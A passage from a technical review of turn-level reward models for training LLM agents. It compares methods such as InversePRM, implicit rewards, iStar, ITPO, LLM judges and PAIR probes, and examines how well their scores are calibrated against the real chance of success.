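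The paper also reports a reinforcement learning experiment on BabyAI and TextCraft, in which PPO training was steadier and reached higher scores with AgentPRM than with the other reward models. But the agent's only reward was the PRM's score for the last turn, so the experiment tests whether the PRM can judge a finished attempt and gives little evidence about whether its scores for earlier turns are good rewards.

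Training on the earlier scores doesn't require special software. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a turn-level $Q$ to the current agent's attempts, then runs ordinary single-response GRPO with $Q$ as the reward. Each round improves the response in one turn under the assumption that the old agent will handle the remaining turns, and the next round fits a new $Q$. Choudhury's loop has the same structure but uses DPO instead of GRPO.

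### Learning from an expert

Choudhury's InversePRM, which needs expert demonstrations but no outcome rewards, starts from the equation that links the value of one turn to the value of the next, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$, and turns it around:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

So any set of $Q$ scores implies a reward for each turn. InversePRM looks for scores whose implied rewards are high for an expert's turns and low for the agent's. Let $d = Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$, where $a'$ is a response that the current agent would give in the next state. The PRM learns as a classifier, with the loss

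$$-\log\sigma(d)\ \text{ for the expert's turns}, \qquad -\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\ \text{ for the agent's turns}$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The agent's turns come from all its earlier versions, so that it can't earn a high score by going back to old mistakes.

In the ALFWorld experiment, the expert was an 8-billion-parameter model trained with feedback from GPT-4o. InversePRM used about 10,000 attempts by the agent as well as the expert's demonstrations. After one round, it succeeded in 82.8% of games, compared with 73.9% for AgentPRM, a lead of 12 games. After two rounds, it led by only one game.

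The demonstrations therefore helped the agent early in training but gave it almost no lasting advantage. This pattern fits Choudhury's explanation that demonstrations show the agent strategies that AgentPRM has to discover by trial and error. The early advantage did not appear in every type of task. In tasks that involve moving two objects, InversePRM's success rate stayed at 35.3% in the first round, while AgentPRM's reached 58.8%.

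InversePRM compares the expert's behaviour with the agent's own attempts, including its mistakes. Direct imitation of the expert did much worse, because an agent trained only on the expert's states hasn't learned what to do after making a mistake.

The bias comes from using resemblance to the expert to measure quality. If the expert in the refund task always finds accounts by email address, the PRM may give a low score to finding one by phone number, although it works equally well. If the expert tends to look up every account twice, the PRM may reward that too. The classifier could even rely on wording, since the expert and the agent are different models that phrase things differently.

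### Learning from information the agent can't see

During training, a developer often has information that the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (2025) gives such information to its critic, a model that evaluates each turn, but not to the agent. In the refund task, a critic with the customer's full order history could detect the wrong order number as soon as the agent enters it, which might be impossible from the conversation alone.

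This method raised success and win rates on ColBench by 6 percentage points over other leading algorithms. In ColBench tasks, an agent works with a partner on back-end programming and front-end design. The gain reflects both the hidden information and the choice of training objective.

A critic with hidden information will sometimes reward luck, such as when the agent guesses an order number without checking and happens to be right. But it also penalises the same guess for every customer for whom it is wrong, so if the scores are accurate, their average over many attempts is correct. In practice, someone must have the hidden information, which is easy in a simulated shop whose developer wrote the orders but harder in open-ended work where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

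### Reading a reward from two models

A language model's own probabilities can also serve as scores. Take a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a copy $\pi_\phi$, and train the copy to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. If the copy then gives some response a higher probability than the reference does, its training evidently favoured that response. The implicit reward for a turn is

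$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale.

Nobody has to label any turns. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its turns and of the environment's replies. The replies are equally likely whichever model is acting, so they cancel, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

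$$R_\phi(\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

Training only has to make this total agree with the final result, and the division among turns comes for free.

It is less obvious why that division should mean anything. By definition, $\exp(R_\phi(\tau)/\beta)$ equals $\pi_\phi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$. Now average this ratio over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the attempt after turn $t$. The copy's probabilities for those continuations add up to 1, so only the ratio for the turns so far remains. Taking logarithms gives

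$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} r_\phi(s_j,a_j) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(R_\phi(\tau)/\beta)\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t\big]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of value that averages the predicted result over the reference model's possible continuations, giving extra weight to the best ones. The running total therefore behaves like $Q$, and each turn's reward, the change in that total, measures progress.

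Suppose the reference is equally likely to enter either of two order numbers, and the copy enters the right one with probability 0.80 and the wrong one with 0.20. With $\beta = 0.05$, the right number scores +0.024 and the wrong one −0.046. The possible responses in a state can't all score above 0, because the copy can only make some of them more likely by making others less likely.

The derivation holds for any two models, good or bad, so it guarantees that the turn scores are consistent with the predicted total but not that the prediction is correct. With limited data, the copy can also predict the totals correctly but divide them badly among the turns.

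### From tokens to turns

PRIME, a method from 2025, used implicit rewards for single responses and gave every token its own reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents. Their method, iStar, gives one reward to each turn, and differs from PRIME in how it trains the copy. PRIME teaches the copy to predict success, with the loss

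$$-R\log\sigma(R_\phi) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(R_\phi)\big)$$

iStar instead takes pairs of attempts at the same task, a better one $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R_\phi(\tau^+) - R_\phi(\tau^-)\big)$$

which is DPO applied to whole attempts. The reference is the agent's own previous version, so the copy and the reference both change throughout training. The algorithm normalises the turn rewards across the group of attempts and adds them to the usual advantage for the final result.

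The comparison used 7-billion-parameter models, WebShop, and a version of Sokoban with images. RLOO is an algorithm much like GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs, with the spread between runs:

| Training | WebShop | Sokoban with images |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, final reward only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not tested |
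| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar clearly improved on final rewards alone. On WebShop its lead over GiGPO, which needs no second model, is smaller than the spread between runs. The lead in Sokoban is more convincing. All the figures are each method's best validation score, so they are probably a little flattering.

Liu and colleagues also compared turn-level and token-level rewards in the same system. On WebShop, it succeeded 89.1% of the time with turn-level rewards and 82.0% with token-level rewards. Adding the turn rewards to the final reward, instead of keeping the two separate, gave 81.3%. In Sokoban, the success rates were 93.0% with turn-level rewards, 89.1% with token-level rewards and 88.3% with the combined reward. These are single runs, but separate turn-level rewards did best in both environments, which agrees with the experiments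 by Wei and colleagues on merged and per-turn rewards.

iStar requires a second language model, which has to be trained and run alongside the agent. Liu and colleagues found that this adds little compute compared with generating the attempts. For the same number of GPU-hours, iStar generally did better than the other methods, partly because its agents learned to finish in fewer turns.

The paper misstates its gains on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each speaker has a private goal. It reports improvements of 14% and 48% over the best ordinary training, but the scores, which GPT-4o assigned on a scale of 0 to 10, rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. Those are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

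An earlier version, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), argued that implicit rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so can't change which policy is best. The later version's theory section rightly leaves this argument out. The proof drops a term that vanishes only if the agent has not moved away from the reference model. The shaping theorem also doesn't cover an algorithm that credits each turn with only its own reward, as Setlur and colleagues' method does.

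A more useful result in the earlier version is that an agent maximising only the implicit rewards would move towards the copy, which is a model trained by DPO. Using the turn rewards alone would therefore be a roundabout way of doing DPO. In SOTOPIA, GRPO with final rewards did much better than DPO, and combining final and turn rewards did better still, so the final reward seems essential to the method.

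### Dividing the final reward among turns

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses implicit rewards for conversations with simulated users about maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. Its method, ITPO, trains the copy with PRIME's loss and then adds up the token rewards within each turn. Liu and colleagues say that loss can be used only when the result is success or failure, but ITPO applies it to any final reward between 0 and 1.

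Adding up the token rewards in each turn gives steadier scores. In one tutoring conversation, the token rewards kept fluctuating during training, but from the 20th update onwards the first response, in which the tutor cleared up an ambiguity, always had the highest turn score. Across the tutoring data, the ranking of turns also settled much sooner than the ranking of tokens. Steady scores can still be wrong, and long responses may get more extreme scores simply because their sums have more terms.

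The size of the totals drifts from update to update, and a variant called Norm-ITPO corrects for this. It uses the implicit scores $\mathcal R_k$ only to divide the real final reward $R$ among the turns:

$$\tilde r_k = R\cdot\frac{\exp(\mathcal R_k/\eta)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathcal R_j/\eta)}$$

A small $\eta$ gives nearly all the reward to the highest-scoring turn, and a large $\eta$ divides it almost evenly among the turns. If each turn's score for the refund equalled its progress, $\eta = 0.2$ would give the five turns 0.09, 0.06, 0.01, 0.42 and 0.42.

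The turn rewards now always add up to the final reward, so extra turns can't increase the total. But no turn can get a negative reward. The turn with the wrong order number gets 0.01, while every turn of a failed attempt gets 0, including the good ones.

Combining this with GRPO can cancel the division of reward among turns. GRPO compares turn $k$ with turn $k$ of the other attempts and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If only one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, each of its turns gets the usual advantage of +2.65, whatever its share of the reward. RLOO keeps the differences between turns because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

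Wang and colleagues report that ITPO consistently did better than final rewards, PRIME's token rewards and a prompted judge, whether they combined it with PPO, GRPO or RLOO.

### Does a turn make the right answer more likely?

If the right answer is known, the agent itself can supply a score without training another model. After each turn, the developer inserts the right answer $y^*$ and reads off the probability that the agent gives it. The reward is the change in log-probability:

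$$r_t = \log\pi(y^*\mid s_{t+1}) - \log\pi(y^*\mid s_t)$$

If a search raises the probability of the right name from 0.10 to 0.60, it earns a reward of $\log 6$, or about 1.8. Repeating the search earns roughly nothing. The rewards add up to the total change in log probability between the start and the end, so an agent can't collect more by repeating the same searches.

IGPO uses this information gain as a reward. TIPS uses it for potential-based shaping, with probabilities from a teacher model that lags behind the agent. Both need an extra model pass for each turn but no extra rollouts.

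The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which isn't always a good guide to the value of a turn. If a question asks where a film's director was born, finding the director's name is necessary but may barely change the probability of the right town. Both methods also need a specific answer to insert. A refund task has no such answer, because success depends on the state of the shop's database, and several different sequences of actions can lead to the right state.

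### Asking another model

A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate the agent's turns. It needs no training data and can evaluate things that are difficult to check with a program. In one common design, the judge rates each turn as it happens, for example from 1 to 10. In another, it reads the finished conversation and gives each turn a weight $w_k$, so that the turn's reward is $w_kR$, where $R$ is the final reward. This second design only redistributes the final reward, so every turn's reward is zero when $R$ is zero. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline.

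The main drawback of using a model as the judge is the number of calls. With eight attempts per task and 20 turns per attempt, rating every turn takes 160 calls, and this is repeated for every task in every training update. Wang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter open model as the judge because commercial ones were too slow and expensive. The rewards also inherit the judge's biases. It may score fluent explanations above correct actions, and such errors are hard to average out because the same judge tends to repeat them.

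### Reading the agent's internal states

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) avoids the judge by using the agent's hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. Earlier research found that probes can often predict whether a model's answer is correct. Kim and colleagues asked whether probes still work when the agent has already made a mistake.

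In one test, GPT-4o-mini replaced one earlier turn in each attempt with a plausible error, leaving the turn under evaluation unchanged. The probes performed much worse. In a harder test, the probes had to distinguish turns that continued an error from turns that repaired it, and they performed at or below chance. The hidden states apparently show whether a turn fits with what came before, which is different from whether it is correct. In the refund example, a probe might give a low score to the turn that corrects the order number because that turn contradicts the previous one.

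Attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on different parts of the text, held up better. PAIR therefore combines the two. With $h$ for the hidden state and $a$ for a set of attention statistics, it computes

$$s_1 = \sigma(w_1\cdot h + b_1), \qquad s_2 = \sigma(w_2\cdot[a,\,s_1] + b_2)$$

The first score measures how well a turn fits, and the second corrects it. Both classifiers are simple, and the agent has already computed their inputs, so scoring a turn takes almost no extra compute. Someone has to collect labelled attempts, with and without errors, but only once. One risk is that the classifiers stay fixed while training changes the agent's internal states.

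Kim and colleagues used these scores to train a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on two collections of tool-use tasks, GTA and ToolBench. They tested IGPO, TIPS and a GPT-4o-mini judge on the same tasks:

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Hidden-state probe | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| TIPS | 18.6% | 34.8% |
| IGPO | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| Judge | 23.9% | 42.0% |
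| PAIR, original scores | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PAIR, adjusted scores | 24.9% | 45.0% |

The agent did worse on GTA with the hidden-state probe than with final rewards, as expected if the probe penalises repairs. PAIR and the judge both improved on final rewards. The small lead for IGPO and the poor result for TIPS are weak evidence about those methods in general, because these tasks often have no single right answer.

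PAIR's lead over the judge is less secure than it looks in the table. On GTA the lead is 1 point, and results varied by about 4 points between runs. The lead also depends on an adjustment that raises a turn's score if it is above the average of the earlier turns and lowers it if it is below. Without this adjustment, PAIR was slightly behind the judge on both collections. The paper describes the adjustment only for PAIR, and the judge might have gained as much from it. PAIR's main advantage is that it gets similar results without calling another model thousands of times.

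### Variance, bias and cost compared

| Source of the score | Variance | Main source of bias | Extra rollouts | Required data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | Falls with more rollouts | The model that completes the rollouts | Many for each turn | Final rewards and states that can be restored |
| TD estimates | Higher as $\lambda$ approaches 1 | The PRM's own predictions | None | Final rewards |
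| InversePRM | Falls with more demonstrations | The expert's habits | None | Expert demonstrations |
| Critic with hidden information | Lower than without the information | Errors in the critic | None | Final rewards and the hidden information |
| Implicit rewards | High for tokens, lower for turns | Wrong totals, or totals badly divided among turns | None | Final rewards or ranked attempts |
| Information gain | Low | The model's beliefs | None | The right answer |
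| Judge | Low to moderate | The judge's preferences | None | Instructions for the judge |
| PAIR | Low | Artificial errors in the training data | None | Turns labelled as correct or incorrect |

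## Do the scores match the real chance of success?

In the tests published so far, the scores mostly don't match the real chance of success. Process reward models for mathematics overestimate it, especially on hard problems, and so do agents that state their own confidence. Training on labelled attempts can bring the average score down to about the right level. But a turn-level reward needs to distinguish a promising attempt from a failing one at the same task, and training a model to do that is much harder.

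### Measuring calibration

A PRM is calibrated if success follows a score of $c$ in a share $c$ of cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid M_\phi(s_t,a_t)=c]=c$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) tests this by sorting $n$ turns into bins of similar scores. In each bin $b$, it compares the average score $\bar M_b$ with the share of turns that led to success, $\bar R_b$. It then averages the gaps, with more weight for bins that contain more turns:

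$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar M_b-\bar R_b\big|$$

The Brier score uses no bins. It averages the squared difference between each score and the result:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i-R_i)^2$$

Suppose a PRM scores 100 turns. It gives 50 of them a score of 0.90, and 30 of those lead to success. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.50, and 10 of those lead to success. The success rates are 0.60 and 0.20, so both scores are 0.30 too high and the ECE is 0.30. The table compares this PRM with two others on the same turns. AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful turn scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half.

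| PRM | Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Accurate | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant PRM scores every turn 0.40, the average success rate. All its scores fall into one bin, where they are right on average, so its ECE is a perfect 0. But the PRM can't choose between two turns, and because its score never changes, every turn's progress is 0. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn that ECE can reward this kind of collapse.

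The Brier score does distinguish the constant PRM from the accurate one. For a turn with a true chance $p$ and a score $c$, its expected value is

$$(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The first term is the PRM's error, and the second is luck that no PRM could predict. In the example, the second term is 0.20 in every row.

Best-of-N and beam search depend only on the order of the scores, so the overconfident PRM would work as well for them as the accurate one. The size of the scores matters when a developer uses them to decide whether to stop an attempt or how many attempts to make, and it can matter in training.

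### Overestimation in mathematics

Park and colleagues tested whether PRMs can predict how often a particular language model will finish a partial solution correctly. Six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters each wrote eight solutions to every question, then eight continuations from each step of each solution. The share of correct continuations served as the true chance of success. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored highest among small open PRMs on a standard benchmark at the time.

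The team then corrected the PRM by retraining a small part of it on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used quantile regression, which makes the PRM output a low, a middle and a high estimate of the chance of success. For the estimate $q$ at quantile $\beta$ and an observed success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-q)+(1-\beta)\max(0,q-\tilde p)$$

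At $\beta=0.1$, training penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the PRM learns to give low estimates. The table shows the ECE before correction and the ECE of the middle estimate after correction. MATH500 contains problems like those in the training data, and AIME contains 60 much harder problems.

| Model writing the solutions | Solves, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 | Solves, AIME | ECE, AIME |
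|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 → 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 → 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 → 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 → 0.07 |

For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the uncorrected PRM's scores were tolerably accurate on MATH500 but badly wrong on AIME. Overestimates of the chance of success made up 97% of the squared error on AIME.

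The correction used no AIME problems. If the PRM had only learned R1-Qwen-7B's average on MATH, it would have predicted about 0.76 on AIME, so its predictions must reflect the greater difficulty of these problems. It is less clear whether the PRM can tell good steps from bad ones within an AIME problem. Because the Llama model almost never solves one, the PRM could get an almost perfect ECE on that model by predicting nearly 0 every time.

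Simpler corrections did worse on AIME. Temperature scaling divides the PRM's internal scores for "good" and "bad" by a constant. This can pull 0.95 down towards 0.50 but never below it, so it helps little when the true chance is 0.10. Two other standard methods, isotonic regression and histogram binning, can go lower, but they always convert a given score to the same new value. If a score of 0.95 corresponds to a true chance of 0.80 on one set of problems and 0.20 on another, no single new value is accurate for both.

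The success rate measured from eight continuations is unreliable for any one step, with a standard error of 0.18 when the true chance is 0.50. Most of this noise cancels out when averaged over the many steps in a bin, so it can't explain an ECE of 0.51. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only mathematics. Park and colleagues leave agents to future work.

Overestimates do harm when a developer relies on them. To get at least one success with probability $C$ from tries that each succeed with probability $p$, the number of tries needed is

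$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For $C=0.99$, this is seven tries if $p$ is 0.50 but only one if $p$ is 0.99. On MATH500 the uncorrected PRM led to an average of 1.04 tries per question, even for the Llama model, whose accuracy stayed at 23%. The cautious estimate from the corrected PRM led to about 41 tries and 46% accuracy, close to the 48% from always making 64.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. ReasonEval, another PRM in the study, was already fairly well calibrated. When it chose among 64 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it picked a correct one for 53% of questions. A solution taken at random was correct 67% of the time, and the badly calibrated Qwen PRM picked a correct one for 82% of questions.

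### One PRM, many policies

A PRM's input includes the question and the steps so far, but not which model will continue. It therefore gives a partial solution the same score whether the small Llama model or the much stronger Qwen model will finish it, and that score can't be right for both. Park and colleagues dealt with this by correcting the PRM separately for each model.

That works for a fixed model, but training keeps changing the agent. The first round of Choudhury's training raised the agent's success rate by 9 points, so a PRM that perfectly predicted the old agent's chances at the start of a task would underestimate the new agent's by 9 points on average. The error would be largest in the states where the agent had improved most.

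A score can also be wrong about success because its training labels, such as hard labels or judgements of correctness, measured something else. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested the same Qwen PRM against human correctness labels for 3,400 solutions. After a simple correction fitted to 100 solutions, its ECE was 0.012. Weak models often fail even after a correct step, so a PRM can judge steps well and still greatly overestimate the chance of success.

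Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested their own company's judge model, which estimates how likely a finished answer is to be right without seeing the reference answer. They had calibrated it on problems of mixed difficulty. On problems that the model in training mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right. The judge was still good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89.

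### Agents' confidence in their own success

For agents, the closest evidence comes from stated confidence, a number the agent writes down as it works. This is not a PRM score, and agents normally get no training in making the estimate, but it does show how hard it is to predict the result of a long task partway through.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks. They tested five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on two sets of hard web-search questions, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Each agent could search the web and open pages up to 80 times, and made eight attempts at each question.

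Halfway through an attempt, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34. Both ECEs equal the difference between average confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if the agents were overconfident in practically every confidence bin. Their low estimates, as well as their high ones, overstated the chance of success.

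Confidence was also a poor guide to which attempts would succeed. Its average AUROC was 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 90% of the way through, then rose to 0.85 at the end. Measures based on the probabilities of the agent's tokens did no better halfway through, and combining them with stated confidence didn't help. About 68% of the attempts with a halfway confidence below 80% failed, compared with 62% of all attempts, so stopping those attempts would have been only slightly better than stopping attempts at random.

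The low AUROC partly reflects real uncertainty. Halfway through a search, the result may depend on pages the agent hasn't found yet, in which case even an ideal predictor couldn't separate future successes from failures. But this uncertainty doesn't explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated predictor with no information about an attempt would give it a 31% chance of success, not 77%.

Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to agents changing direction. Agents explicitly abandoned their current line of search in 87% of BrowseComp attempts, on average 8.5 times per attempt. Early confidence seems to describe a line of search that the agent later drops. In the five steps before the last change of direction, confidence had almost no correlation with success (below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of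 changing direction, because steps after the last change are also nearer the end of the attempt, when the agent has more information.

Outcomes were more predictable on coding tasks. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands leave lasting changes, such as edited files, which make it harder to start again in a new direction. An agent that can always go back to the search page gives fewer early signs of how its attempt will end.

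Tools can also affect an agent's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that evidence tools, such as web search, return noisy information and make agents overconfident. Verification tools, such as a code interpreter, give definite feedback that keeps confidence closer to the real chance of success.

### Training confidence on final results

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained stated confidence to behave more like a PRM score. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent wrote its chance of success, $c$, with every action. The basic reward for the estimate was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. For a true chance $p$, the expected reward is

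$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

which is highest when $c=p$. The labels cost nothing extra, because GRPO already runs several attempts at each task.

The main experiment trained the agent in ALFWorld with four versions of this reward. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant prediction, calculated from the paper's success rates.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all turns | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 | about 0 |
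| Brier, all turns | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier, first three turns | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 | 0.161 |

Hathidara points out that much of the large fall in ECE comes from learning the average success rate. Over all turns, two of the four trained agents had a Brier score no more than 0.002 better than the constant prediction. The gain was slightly clearer over the first three turns, at up to 15%.

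About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of turns belonged to a successful attempt, so failed attempts were on average about four times as long as successful ones. A late turn is therefore usually part of a failure, whatever the agent did in it. Over all turns, the turn number alone predicted the result better than the agent's confidence did. A PRM can therefore score well on a test that pools every turn just by tracking how long an attempt has run.

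To avoid this, Hathidara looked at the first three turns and separated differences between tasks from differences between attempts at the same task. Training raised the AUROC between tasks from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only the largest gain was statistically clear. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, with no clear improvement. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task were going wrong.

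A PRM can be well calibrated without distinguishing good turns from bad ones, which is a serious limitation for turn-level rewards. Suppose a PRM scores every turn of a refund task at 0.40, the agent's average success rate for the task. It would be well calibrated, but because the scores never change, the turn with the wrong order number would get a progress score of 0, the same as the turn that corrects it.

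The results in TextWorld, another text game, were more encouraging. The AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three turns, but there was no gain over the whole attempt. Each version of the reward had only one training run.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) instead scored whole attempts after they finished. Its method summarises the agent's token probabilities in 48 statistics, such as how much the probabilities vary within and between steps. A logistic regression then turns these statistics into an estimated chance of success. On HLE, the ECE was 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.031 for the new score. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so the method mostly corrected the level of confidence and was not much better at telling successful attempts from failed ones.

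The method's calibration didn't always carry over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied it to HLE. It ranked attempts as well as it did after training on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645), but it was far too confident about them (ECE 0.504).

Training on seven sets of questions at once worked better. On GAIA, a set of research tasks kept out of training, this general version had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA. However, its Brier score was worse, at 0.245 compared with 0.233. Predicting 0.50 for every attempt would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the general version.

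### Human labels for agents' turns

Another way to test scores is to compare them with human judgements of each turn. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks. The tasks involve answering questions from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), web research (GAIA), calling software functions (BFCL) and customer service (τ²-Bench). Annotators gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

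- +1 for a correct step that advances the task
- 0 for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as a redundant restatement or a request to a valid web page that fails to load
- −1 for a wrong or harmful step.

After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the refund example, the second account lookup would probably get 0 and the wrong order number −1. Correcting the number and then submitting the form would each get +1, which they would not under the first-mistake rule. Submitting the form without correcting the number would get −1.

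Two annotators labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They had seen suggested labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 attempts without these suggestions and matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 general-purpose language models, not trained PRMs, to act as judges and label the same steps. Step accuracy is the share of steps labelled correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of attempts in which the judge finds the first wrong step, or correctly finds none.

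| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |

The best judge's step accuracy was close to that of the people who worked without suggestions. But accuracy can overstate a judge's ability here because most steps are correct. Based on the benchmark's published statistics, a judge that called every step correct would score roughly 63%, and eight of the 20 judges scored lower than that. Finding the first error is a harder test, since a judge can recognise that later steps are wrong without knowing which step went wrong first.

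Fan and colleagues examined two judges' mistakes in detail and found that both were biased towards the label "correct". The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. A PRM with this bias would reward an agent for repeating a search or looking up the same account twice.

The newest of the 20 judges date from around the start of 2026, so current models may well do better. In newer work on small models, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained judges to write down their reasoning, label each step and predict the final result. They rewarded the judges only for predicting the result. The first-error accuracy of their best 4-billion-parameter judge on the agent benchmark rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

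The same method raised that model's score for finding errors in mathematics from 60.3 to 85.2. The difference fits the team's theory. In mathematics, whether the answer is right depends almost entirely on whether the steps are valid, so a judge that learns to predict the result also learns to check the steps. The link is weaker in agent tasks, so the result is a poorer guide to the quality of each step.

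### From labels to chances of success

Step accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because a judge could label every step correctly and still give no estimate of the chance of success. The benchmark's statistics imply that roughly 43% of the steps people labelled correct came from failed attempts, so a +1 label can't be read as a prediction that the agent will succeed.

One way to turn labels into chances of success is to count how often tasks succeeded after each label. *SCRIBE* (2026) does this with a judge that rates an agent's sub-goals from 0 to 3. It keeps a separate count for each type of sub-goal and uses a lookup table to adjust the rewards to match the success rates. If tasks succeed as often after a 2 as after a 3, the table raises the reward for a 2.

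The same counting, applied to the human labels in *AgentProcessBench*, would give a correct step a value of about 0.57, a neutral one just under 0.30 and an incorrect one about 0.10. These are averages across datasets that differ widely. Success followed a correct step about 75% of the time on HotpotQA but only about 43% on GAIA. The values also depend on which agents made the attempts, so a developer would have to update the table as an agent improved. Like the correctness labels it is built from, the table can't distinguish a decisive step from a routine one.

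Labels can still help a developer choose between finished attempts, even if they aren't probabilities. On GAIA, Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight attempts at each task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, accuracy was 56.6% using only the predicted final result and 64.2% using the step labels as well. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the gain would be about four tasks.

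Neutral steps would still be hard to score even with a much better judge, because their value often depends on what happens later. A search that finds nothing may rule out a wrong answer, and a page that seems irrelevant may contain a name the agent needs ten turns later. The judges in this benchmark read the complete attempt, so they could check whether the agent later used what it had found. A PRM that scores turns as they happen has to estimate how likely the agent is to do so.

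## What does a badly calibrated score do to training?

Bad calibration harms training when the errors differ between the turns or attempts that the algorithm compares, or when they add up as it sums scores. An error that is the same everywhere mostly cancels out. So a reward model whose scores are far from the real chance of success can still train a better agent than one with a smaller average error.

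### Errors that cancel

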